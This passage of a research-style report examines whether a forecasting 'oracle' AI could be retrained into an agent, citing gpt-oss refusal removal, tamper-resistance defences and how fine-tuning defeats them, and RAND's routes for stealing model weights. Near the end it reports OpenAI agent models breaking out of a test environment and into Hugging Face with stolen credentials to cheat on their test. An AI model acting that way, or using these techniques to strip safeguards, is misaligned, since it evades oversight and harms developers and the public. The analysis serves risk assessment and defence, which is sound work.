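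Olmo practised mainly on questions with checkable answers, not on long tasks with tools. Agents may need a larger share of compute for practice, because their attempts can be longer and the chips must wait while the tools run. Figures from commercial developers might settle the question, but Morrison and colleagues describe them as almost entirely unreported.

For a few hundred dollars, a competent programmer could probably teach a capable oracle to issue commands in the right format and finish short tasks. Building an agent that rivals the best commercial ones is much harder, because it requires thousands of varied tasks with reliable scoring, many sandboxes and people with rare experience. Money can buy some of this, but putting it together takes time.

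### OpenAI's worst-case experiment

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. Before the release, it tested how much more dangerous this kind of training could make the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a good reinforcement learning system and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. This description would also fit a well-funded thief of an oracle.

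They first used reinforcement learning to stop gpt-oss from refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it reasoned. In some training questions, it had to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line, hacking tools and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

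The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. On one test of long written answers, its score rose from zero to above that of the experts. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also compared the retrained model with o3, a leading model it had released in April 2025. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average.

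The training achieved little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by a forerunner of o3, but this brought no improvement.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the weights.

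The experiment is good evidence about gpt-oss because OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. But the training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were also simple, and more elaborate ones might have produced higher scores.

The experiment is weaker evidence about oracles because gpt-oss was already an agent. OpenAI had already put it through extensive reinforcement learning and taught it to use a browser. Most of its remaining failures in cybersecurity came from weak general agent skills. It managed time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. An oracle would start with much less of this skill, so the same training might improve it more, but it might still end up less skilled.

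The result is also weak evidence about the models of 2026. Retraining could not raise gpt-oss far above its original capabilities, so the starting model largely set the limit. With a stronger one, the same attacker could get further for the same money, and o3 is no longer close to the best models available. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model.

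### Does training add ability or reveal it?

Some researchers think pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability and reinforcement learning mostly makes the model use it reliably. Others think reinforcement learning teaches the model to do things it could not do before.

A common test compares pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts has a pass@16 of about 81 per cent. If training raises pass@1 to 70 per cent and leaves pass@16 roughly unchanged, the model could already solve most of the problems before training and has just become more consistent.

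*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found roughly this pattern. The researchers pretrained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and used the rest of a fixed budget for reinforcement learning. Pass@1 rose in every case. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. But in the smallest model, with only 20 million parameters, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has.

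They also found that reinforcement learning helped only after enough pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the computing budget for reinforcement learning was 5 per cent when the budget was small and 32 per cent when it was large. This suggests that more reinforcement learning can't easily make up for a weak starting model, which gives someone who wants to build a capable agent a reason to steal a strong one.

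The gpt-oss experiment fits the first view fairly well. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges given 367 tries at each. It apparently had much of the necessary ability but used it too rarely to be dependable.

For long tasks, though, the distinction between revealing an ability and adding one matters less. By the previous section's arithmetic for runs without retries, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even a pass@16 test. If training raises its reliability to 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Training has then revealed an ability if we judge the model by single steps, but added one if we judge it by the whole task.

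The answer affects how evaluators should test an oracle. If training only reveals ability the oracle already has, evaluators could estimate the danger of a converted oracle by giving the original many attempts at each problem. If training adds ability, or if small gains in reliability multiply over many steps, this method would underestimate the danger. Retraining the model, as OpenAI did, is safer.

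### Would this work on a Predictor?

All of these results come from models that write text. The Predictor returns only probabilities, so it has no obvious way to write a command. An operator could get around this in several ways.

The simplest way to retrain an oracle to act is to keep the planner from the previous section and train the Predictor's estimates on results. After each attempt, an update raises the estimates for actions that led to success and lowers the others. The estimates gradually stop representing probabilities and come to represent preferences between actions.

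Another way is to retrain the Explainer, which already writes text. Bengio and colleagues pair this trained component with the Predictor to propose statements that might help answer a question. If asked why a machine has stopped, the Explainer might suggest a blown fuse or a worn bearing, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each one is. An operator could fine-tune the Explainer on trajectories until it proposes commands instead of causes, and use the Predictor to rate them. Someone could also attach a new output layer to the Predictor and train it to write text, since most of the network's knowledge would be in the earlier layers.

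These methods should work if the Predictor is internally similar to a language model, and there is some reason to expect this. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported in 2025 that LawZero would use open-source AI models to train its system. If this means the Predictor starts as an open-weight language model, retraining it would be much like retraining any other. An attacker might then prefer to retrain the original open model, unless LawZero's training had made the Predictor much more capable.

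An experiment on commercial models suggests that estimating probabilities and acting can coexist in one set of weights. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven language models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probability of each possible cause and of the event given each cause. By the laws of probability, the second set of answers determines the first. For example, if three faults have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and make a breakdown 80, 40 and 10 per cent likely, the chance of a breakdown must be 54 per cent.

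None of the seven models had gone through Predictor-style training. Even so, the direct answers of the two most consistent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. Others did worse, and the inconsistencies of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 remained however Potash worded the question. The problems were small and self-contained, and the experiment asked models that can already act to make forecasts, which is the reverse of turning a Predictor into an agent. The results make a deep incompatibility between forecasting and acting less likely, but they don't show how easily a Predictor would learn to act.

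It also suggests a way to measure the damage from retraining. In all seven models, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. An operator who wants an agent that still forecasts well could repeat these questions during retraining and stop if the answers became less consistent, even without knowing the correct answers.

Retraining removes the basis of LawZero's safety argument, whatever its effect on the forecasts. The theorem relies on consequence-invariance, and reinforcement learning on tasks breaks that condition. The bound therefore no longer covers the retrained model, even if an adapter has changed the equivalent of 0.4 per cent of the weights.

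LawZero does not appear to have published a trained Predictor on which anyone could try this. In late November 2026, its research page listed papers about the design and an experiment on existing open-weight language models, but no prototype. The list was incomplete, since it lacked the July paper with the theorem. But that paper leaves testing to future work, and two weeks after its date LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. If working products follow in 2027 as planned, LawZero could retrain one as an agent before anyone outside has the weights, and measure how much it can then do.

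## Making weights hard to retrain

A developer can't control what other people do with a copy of an oracle's weights, but it can try to prepare the weights so that retraining them is slow or fails. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it keeps working after someone deliberately changes the model. Most of this research is on open-weight language models, which anyone can already retrain, but the same methods could protect an oracle whose weights had leaked.

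### Why refusals offer little protection

Developers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Light fine-tuning or a direct edit to the weights can remove these refusals and leave the model's other abilities largely intact. OpenAI removed them as the first step of its gpt-oss experiment. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports five fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. After these attacks, harmful requests succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time on average. Three methods of strengthening refusals did no better, though two of them were applied to different base models.

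Model versions without refusals are easy to find. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for them, though many are probably variants of the same originals.

The Predictor doesn't rely on refusals, since its guardrail is a separate check. But a developer might make a different kind of oracle by training an ordinary language model to reply only with probabilities. Like refusal training, this would leave the model's older abilities in place, and fine-tuning could probably remove the restriction just as easily.

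### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that fine-tuning could not remove. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has some ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on a forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker might. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.
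2. It measures how well the attack worked on the copy.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.
4. It also adjusts them to preserve the model's behaviour on other subjects.

In mathematical terms, the training minimises

a × (success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to other abilities)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The measure of success matters a great deal. When the researchers simply rewarded errors by the attacked copy, the model learned to make enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the copy spread its probability over many possible next words throughout the simulated attack.

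Llama 3 8B scored 70.5 per cent on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The version protected with TAR scored 28.1. Twenty-six different attacks, by default of 500 steps each, raised its score to an average of only 35.2. The same attacks raised the score of a model protected by an older method from 31.2 to 64.9. However, TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three versions of the model, covering biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity.

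Averaging over 26 attacks also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try several and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that TAR was less reliable against some attacks that trained only a small part of the weights or used unfamiliar learning rates (the size of each adjustment). Qi and others got around TAR in 2025 with minor changes to the training settings, according to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests for such safeguards and finds that current defences of this general kind, which are added after pretraining, largely fail under systematic attack.

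### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove a subject from a finished model. RMU, the older method in the TAR comparison, is an unlearning method. It trains the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces scrambled activity inside the network, while other text produces the same activity as before. Another method, circuit breaking, pushes the internal activity for harmful text away from its original pattern.

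Both make the knowledge hard to reach, but they apparently leave much of it in the weights. On the biosecurity test, attacks on the RMU model recovered about 88 per cent of the original score above guessing, compared with 22 per cent for TAR. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing methods of this sort. In their own tests, circuit breaking failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the forbidden subject. A user could therefore undo the protection by accident while adapting the model to harmless work.

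### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning about biological threats in the first place. They searched the pretraining data for related terms and set aside every document that contained at least two. In one version they removed all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In another, they used a small AI model to check some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

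They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights and attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning, which made the defence more than ten times as durable as the earlier ones.

The attack took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily run it for longer, but they expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The dataset in their attack came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

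When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could still use it. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the relevant passage. A model with a search tool can find such passages itself, but a person could often find them too, so the model may add little danger.

The models were weaker than other open models of similar size, and answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of whether a model could help with laboratory work. Still, the experiment is good evidence that leaving knowledge out of a model protects better than hiding it later.

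### What happened to Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight biological model trained on genomes instead of text. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data so that it would not help people design dangerous human viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) and another 2025 study, by Black and others, partly restored the missing ability by fine-tuning.

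Righetti and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, then tested whether this still required expertise in biology. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the work in a weekend with help from a coding agent. The model became clearly better at predicting the viruses in its new training data. Its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant, so this test alone is weak evidence of a general ability. The team thinks the result adds little risk for now because other public models already do better.

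Evo 2's developers had left publicly available data out of its training data. Filtering gives much less protection when anyone can download the missing data than when an attacker has to create it or persuade experts to help. This is why Righetti and colleagues want tighter control over new datasets on dangerous viruses.

### Training a model away from a subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the documents most related to medicine from the pretraining data, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

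They then counted how many tokens of biomedical papers an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one. The last column of the table assumes their usual 20 pretraining tokens per weight.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | Filtering with suppression | Last figure as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 | 0.017% |
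| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.010% |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 in the largest model, but it still failed in every case. By the formula for training compute, an attack of 2.09 million tokens on that model takes about half a minute on one chip. The number of attack tokens, as a share of pretraining tokens, did not grow with the size of the model. If that share held for a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion pretraining tokens, the attacker would need about 1.5 billion tokens and $1,300 of computing. The money would be a trivial obstacle, but the attacker would need about ten times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues had in their attack dataset.

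The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models failed even with 305 million tokens, while 100,000 were enough to defeat filtering alone in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. Their experiment measured how well a model predicts medical text, which may mainly require learning vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* used expert questions that require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller.

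*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the more general objection that how long a model resists retraining also depends on the attack, including which weights the attacker trains and how large the adjustments are. Even a model that contains no information about a subject might learn it quickly, so the absence of that information doesn't show that the model will resist retraining.

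### Why agency is harder to block than knowledge

All these defences target either a narrow subject or a set of harmful requests. To keep a model as an oracle, a defence would have to stop it from learning to act towards goals, which is a much broader ability.

O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to doubt that filtering could do this. They also tested models whose developers had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could bring back the unwanted behaviour. The researchers hypothesise that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies, which require no precise knowledge. If they are right, agency is a poor target for filtering, because a tendency to pursue goals needs no rare facts and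 the skills that make it effective appear in almost every kind of text, including history books that describe plans, manuals that list steps, and bug reports that record what people tried and what happened.

An oracle needs most of the knowledge that an agent needs. One that can predict whether a software patch will interrupt a hospital's booking system knows much of what an agent would need to install the patch safely. Bengio and colleagues want their system to have a detailed causal model of the world. Removing that knowledge to prevent the oracle from being turned into an agent would make it much less useful.

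Suppression would probably face the same problem. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, a measure of error on medical questions rose by 4.09 compared with an unfiltered model. It rose by 0.59 on questions about biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, but only 0.16 on general questions. Planning overlaps with predicting the effects of actions more than medicine overlaps with biology, so suppressing one should harm the other more, though nobody seems to have measured this.

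The attacker could also get enough data to retrain the model as an agent. Existing agents can generate trajectories cheaply and a program can score many tasks automatically, whereas text about dangerous viruses may be expensive to produce.

Training against simulated attacks looks more promising in principle, because the developer doesn't have to separate planning from forecasting in the data. It could simulate someone training the oracle as an agent, penalise success at the tasks and reward the model for keeping its forecasts accurate. But realistic simulations would be expensive. TAR's main tests used 750 rounds of simulated fine-tuning, each with attacks of only 64 steps. If each round instead simulated a reinforcement learning programme like the $160,000 one in the previous section, 750 rounds would cost $120 million, about nine times as much as pretraining the model. Shorter simulations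 would cost less, but the model might not resist an attacker who trained it for longer.

Even a complete success would leave the query loop available, because it needs no retraining.

### Has anyone tried to block agent training?

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to make a model resist agent training in general. The two closest projects were designed to make models resist harmful training while still allowing harmless training.

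Reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing when all its attempts get the same score. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this by training the model to give nearly identical safe answers to harmful requests. It also adds a little noise to unlikely words, which grows into nonsense if an attacker makes those words more likely. The method reduced a measure of harmful behaviour after the attack by an average of 52.4 per cent across three models and four kinds of reinforcement learning, compared with 6.4 per cent for earlier defences. Performance on harmless tasks fell by 0.3 per cent.

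Someone could try to extend this idea to every request, so that reinforcement learning had no variety to learn from on any task. This would suit an oracle badly, because a Predictor that is unsure whether a drug is harmful should split its probability between the two answers, and training it to be certain would make it dishonest. An attacker might also restore variety by first fine-tuning the model on recorded runs. Feng and colleagues propose combining their method with other defences against attackers who begin with ordinary fine-tuning.

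*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect a service that trains models for customers. The customer supplies the tasks and a program that scores the answers, while the company keeps the weights. The company mixes some plainly harmful answers with the model's own and checks which ones the customer's program scores higher. If the harmful ones score higher, the company reverses the scores, so that training discourages what the customer wanted to encourage. Harmless agent training goes ahead as usual.

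An oracle's developer would find it easier not to offer such training at all. Neither that nor the check would stop a thief from training the stolen weights on other computers.

A third approach might slow training of every kind. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* mentions 2026 research by Rosati and others on changing a model's weights without changing its answers. The changes affect curvature, which describes how the training error responds as the weights move and helps determine how fast training can go. In principle, this could make an oracle slow to convert into an agent while leaving its forecasts intact. But the guarantees hold only under particular assumptions about the attack, and an attacker might find another change to the weights that undoes the first. The research concerns fine-tuning generally, not this conversion specifically.

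Tests of retraining are also rare. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model known to have results from adversarial fine-tuning before its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such testing a necessary step and lists other changes a safeguard would have to withstand, such as deleting some weights or merging the model with another. Current safeguards typically fail to withstand this range of changes.

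Researchers could test a defence directly on oracles with a fairly simple experiment. They could take a language model that has had no agent training, apply the defence to one of two copies, and train both on the same agent tasks. They would then compare how much training each copy needed to reach a given success rate, and measure how much forecasting accuracy the protected copy had lost.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge outside the weights

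Data filtering could still limit what a converted oracle can do. If the original model knew little about dangerous viruses, retraining it on programming tasks would not supply that knowledge. But a Predictor used as a guardrail has to recognise dangers, and one that knew little about these viruses might underestimate the risk of a biological experiment.

Filtered models can use information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which a company keeps sensitive material in a separate database and lets the model consult it only for trusted users. An oracle's developer could do the same for the guardrail, which would look up the relevant hazards before estimating the risk of an answer. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the database, but they could still train the oracle to act and connect it to information they found elsewhere.

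## How model weights can be stolen

Anyone who wants to retrain an oracle, or run it without its guardrail, first needs a copy of its weights. If the developer hasn't published them, the copy has to come from a theft or a leak. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, describes in detail how this could happen. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

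### An expensive product in a few files

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Yet the trained weights fit in ordinary files. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples takes up 140 gigabytes, which could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 19 minutes. The largest models need terabytes, and two terabytes would take about four and a half hours over the same connection. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the files first could shorten these times.

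Running a stolen model is cheap compared with training one. RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the $78 million it cost to train GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also has to know the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together. This is harder to protect than the weights because many employees need to know it, and any of them could memorize it. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the files.

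Stealing weights means copying them. The owner's files stay in place and the service keeps running, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also can't get the copy back. If users find a way past an oracle's guardrail, the developer can repair the guardrail for everyone at once, but not in a copy on someone else's server.

### Where the copies are

A developer rarely has just one copy to protect. RAND (2024) considers five settings:

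- **Training.** The cluster of computers that trains the model saves a version of the weights at regular intervals.
- **Research.** Staff fine-tune finished models and run experiments on them.
- **Internal use.** Employees use the company's own models for their work.
- **Public service.** Customers send questions over the internet to a large number of servers, which need the weights in memory to answer.
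- **Customers' premises.** Another organisation runs the model on its own computers.

Many developers rent some of these computers from cloud companies, whose staff and equipment then have to be trustworthy too.

The way a developer offers an oracle affects how many copies of its weights exist. If customers use LawZero's Predictor as a guardrail by sending it questions over the internet, the weights can stay with LawZero. But a hospital might insist on running the guardrail itself because patient data is not allowed to leave the building. That would create another copy, and its safety would depend on the hospital's security.

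### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by what a single operation of theirs can draw on. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| Professional | One capable specialist, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
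| Syndicate or insider | Ten experienced specialists, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| Standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few most important targets |

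An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND puts both in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. The five security levels it recommends to developers correspond to these five classes.

### Thirty-eight routes

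The study lists 38 "attack vectors", or routes, in nine groups. The team found evidence that attackers had already used most of these routes successfully against real organisations. It combined the experts' opinions into a score from 1 to 5 for each route and each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. The table gives the highest score in each group.

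| Group | Routes | Amateur | Professional | Syndicate or insider | Standard state | Top-priority state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code through software flaws | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing genuine accounts and passwords | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
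| Attacking AI software or the model itself | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising suppliers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Recruiting, pressuring or planting people | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The biggest change comes between the lone professional and the syndicate or insider. The syndicate or insider has at least a 60 per cent chance of success with 13 routes, while the professional has that chance with only two, deceiving staff and exploiting software that the company has failed to update. Bribery and extortion, for instance, rise from the lowest score for the professional to the second highest for the syndicate or insider.

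RAND estimates that a standard state operation has at least a 60 per cent chance of succeeding by 18 of the routes, and a top-priority one by 29. States can also do things that criminals rarely can, such as getting their own candidate hired by the developer. RAND gives that route its lowest score for a criminal syndicate and its highest for a top-priority state operation.

Two of the AI-specific routes, model extraction and distillation, copy a model through its answers, so the attacker doesn't need access to the files. RAND scored both low. The next section covers them separately because they work so differently from the rest.

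### From a single step to a whole theft

The team assumed the target was an average technology company with only the most common protections, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft usually takes several such successes in a row, so the scores are not the chances of losing the weights.

Suppose a theft has four independent stages and the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of success at each. The whole theft then succeeds about 24 per cent of the time. If the attacker has a second, equally good route at every stage, the chance of success rises to 91 per cent per stage and about 69 per cent overall. This is why RAND concludes that strong protection against one group of attacks does not protect a company from the others.

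Repeated attempts also make theft more likely. If a developer faced 20 independent operations, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 64 per cent. Real operations might not be independent, since a defence that stops one may stop the next, but a developer whose model several states want can't judge its security by a single attempt.

The scores are also opinions. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but much less about what states can do, or about spying, attacks through suppliers and physical break-ins. They agreed, though, that insiders are a significant risk. RAND suspects that its estimates of the threat may be too low, because the experts probably don't know every method and a state can reuse tools it built for other targets at little extra cost.

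On the other hand, leading AI companies may now be much better protected than the average firm in the exercise. The table is therefore most useful for comparing attackers and routes, and can't be used to estimate how likely a particular company is to lose its weights in 2026.

### The public record

The clearest losses of weights so far were leaks. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, appeared online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND, citing press reports of these two cases, counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because both companies had already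 given copies to outsiders.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal online forum at OpenAI in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so no weights were stolen.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft by an insider. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence at his trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account while discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023 he moved the documents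 to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

The stolen material covered the design of Google's AI chips, the network equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. The department's list of trade secrets includes no model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* MLex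 reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that he is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The case is good evidence that an employee can spend almost a year taking secrets from a company with a large security budget. It is weaker evidence that an employee could steal weights, because two thousand pages are a tiny amount of data compared with a leading model, and engineers who need to read design documents usually don't need to read the weights.

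Secret methods can still be valuable, and RAND (2026) has extended its framework beyond weights to the ideas behind AI systems. But someone who steals only a method must still pay for the training. LawZero publishes much of the method for its oracle, Scientist AI, so the method would be worth less to a thief, and the weights would be the main thing left to steal.

### What silence can and can't show

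As of November 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of weights that the developer of a leading model had kept private. This is some evidence that criminals have not stolen such weights to sell, since they would have to tell buyers, and news of the sale could easily spread. LLaMA's leak became known because someone posted the weights publicly.

A state that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might never notice, so a lack of public reports would be poor evidence that no such theft had happened. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software update that about 18,000 organisations installed. The group then entered more than 200 of them, including several US government departments, and had access for an estimated 14 months before anyone caught it.

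Victims who notice an intrusion may not disclose it. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum became public more than a year after it happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A developer deciding how well to protect a question-answering AI can't infer from the lack of public reports that secret thefts of model weights are rare. Nobody knows what proportion of these thefts become public. As an illustration, if one in ten became public within a few years, and three had taken place, there would still be a 73 per cent chance that the public had heard of none.

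### Attackers that use AI

RAND defined its classes on the assumption that people do most of the work. But in July 2026, some of OpenAI's models, running as agents, themselves broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI says the models found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, worked their way through the company's research environment and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and gained access to secret information that would help them cheat. In one instance they combined stolen credentials with other unknown flaws.

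The German broadcaster DW reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently launched, and a more capable one it had not yet released. DW quotes Hugging Face as saying that an autonomous AI agent system drove the attack "end to end". OpenAI says the aim was to get the answers to a test, not to steal a model's weights, but some of the same skills would help someone steal weights.

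The incident makes part of RAND's table look out of date. In 2024 RAND gave an amateur the lowest score for finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, a professional a 2, and a syndicate a 4. It also marked seven routes as likely to change very rapidly, including deceiving staff and all five AI-specific ones. It did not include finding unknown flaws among them, but OpenAI's models found such flaws two years later. An amateur with unrestricted access to a comparable model might now manage some things that used to require a syndicate.

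AI agents could greatly reduce the labour needed. If a job takes ten specialists three months and agents could do nine-tenths of the work, one person could do the rest in the same time. The attacker would still have to pay for the computing or steal it, as the tool Symantec discovered tries to do.

AI helps less with states' other advantages, such as legal cover, access to communication networks and people who can work undercover. It doesn't make a bribed employee more willing to take the risk, though it might help an attacker choose whom to approach. AI probably makes the most difference to digital theft and to attackers who lack skilled people, and the least to states that already employ thousands of them.

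Tests on simulated networks, like those OpenAI used for gpt-oss, can track this progress. Success in such a test shows that a system can link many steps together. But a simulation without active defenders can't show whether the system would go unnoticed during a real theft, because nobody is looking for intruders, cancelling stolen passwords or disconnecting machines.

Thieves especially need to go unnoticed when stealing weights, because a two-terabyte model takes more than four hours to copy at the speed assumed earlier. A defender who notices after the first hour can still stop most of it from leaving, and a quarter of a model's weights is of little use without the rest. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence than a simulation because it was against a real company, but the answers to a test are much easier to steal than a leading model.

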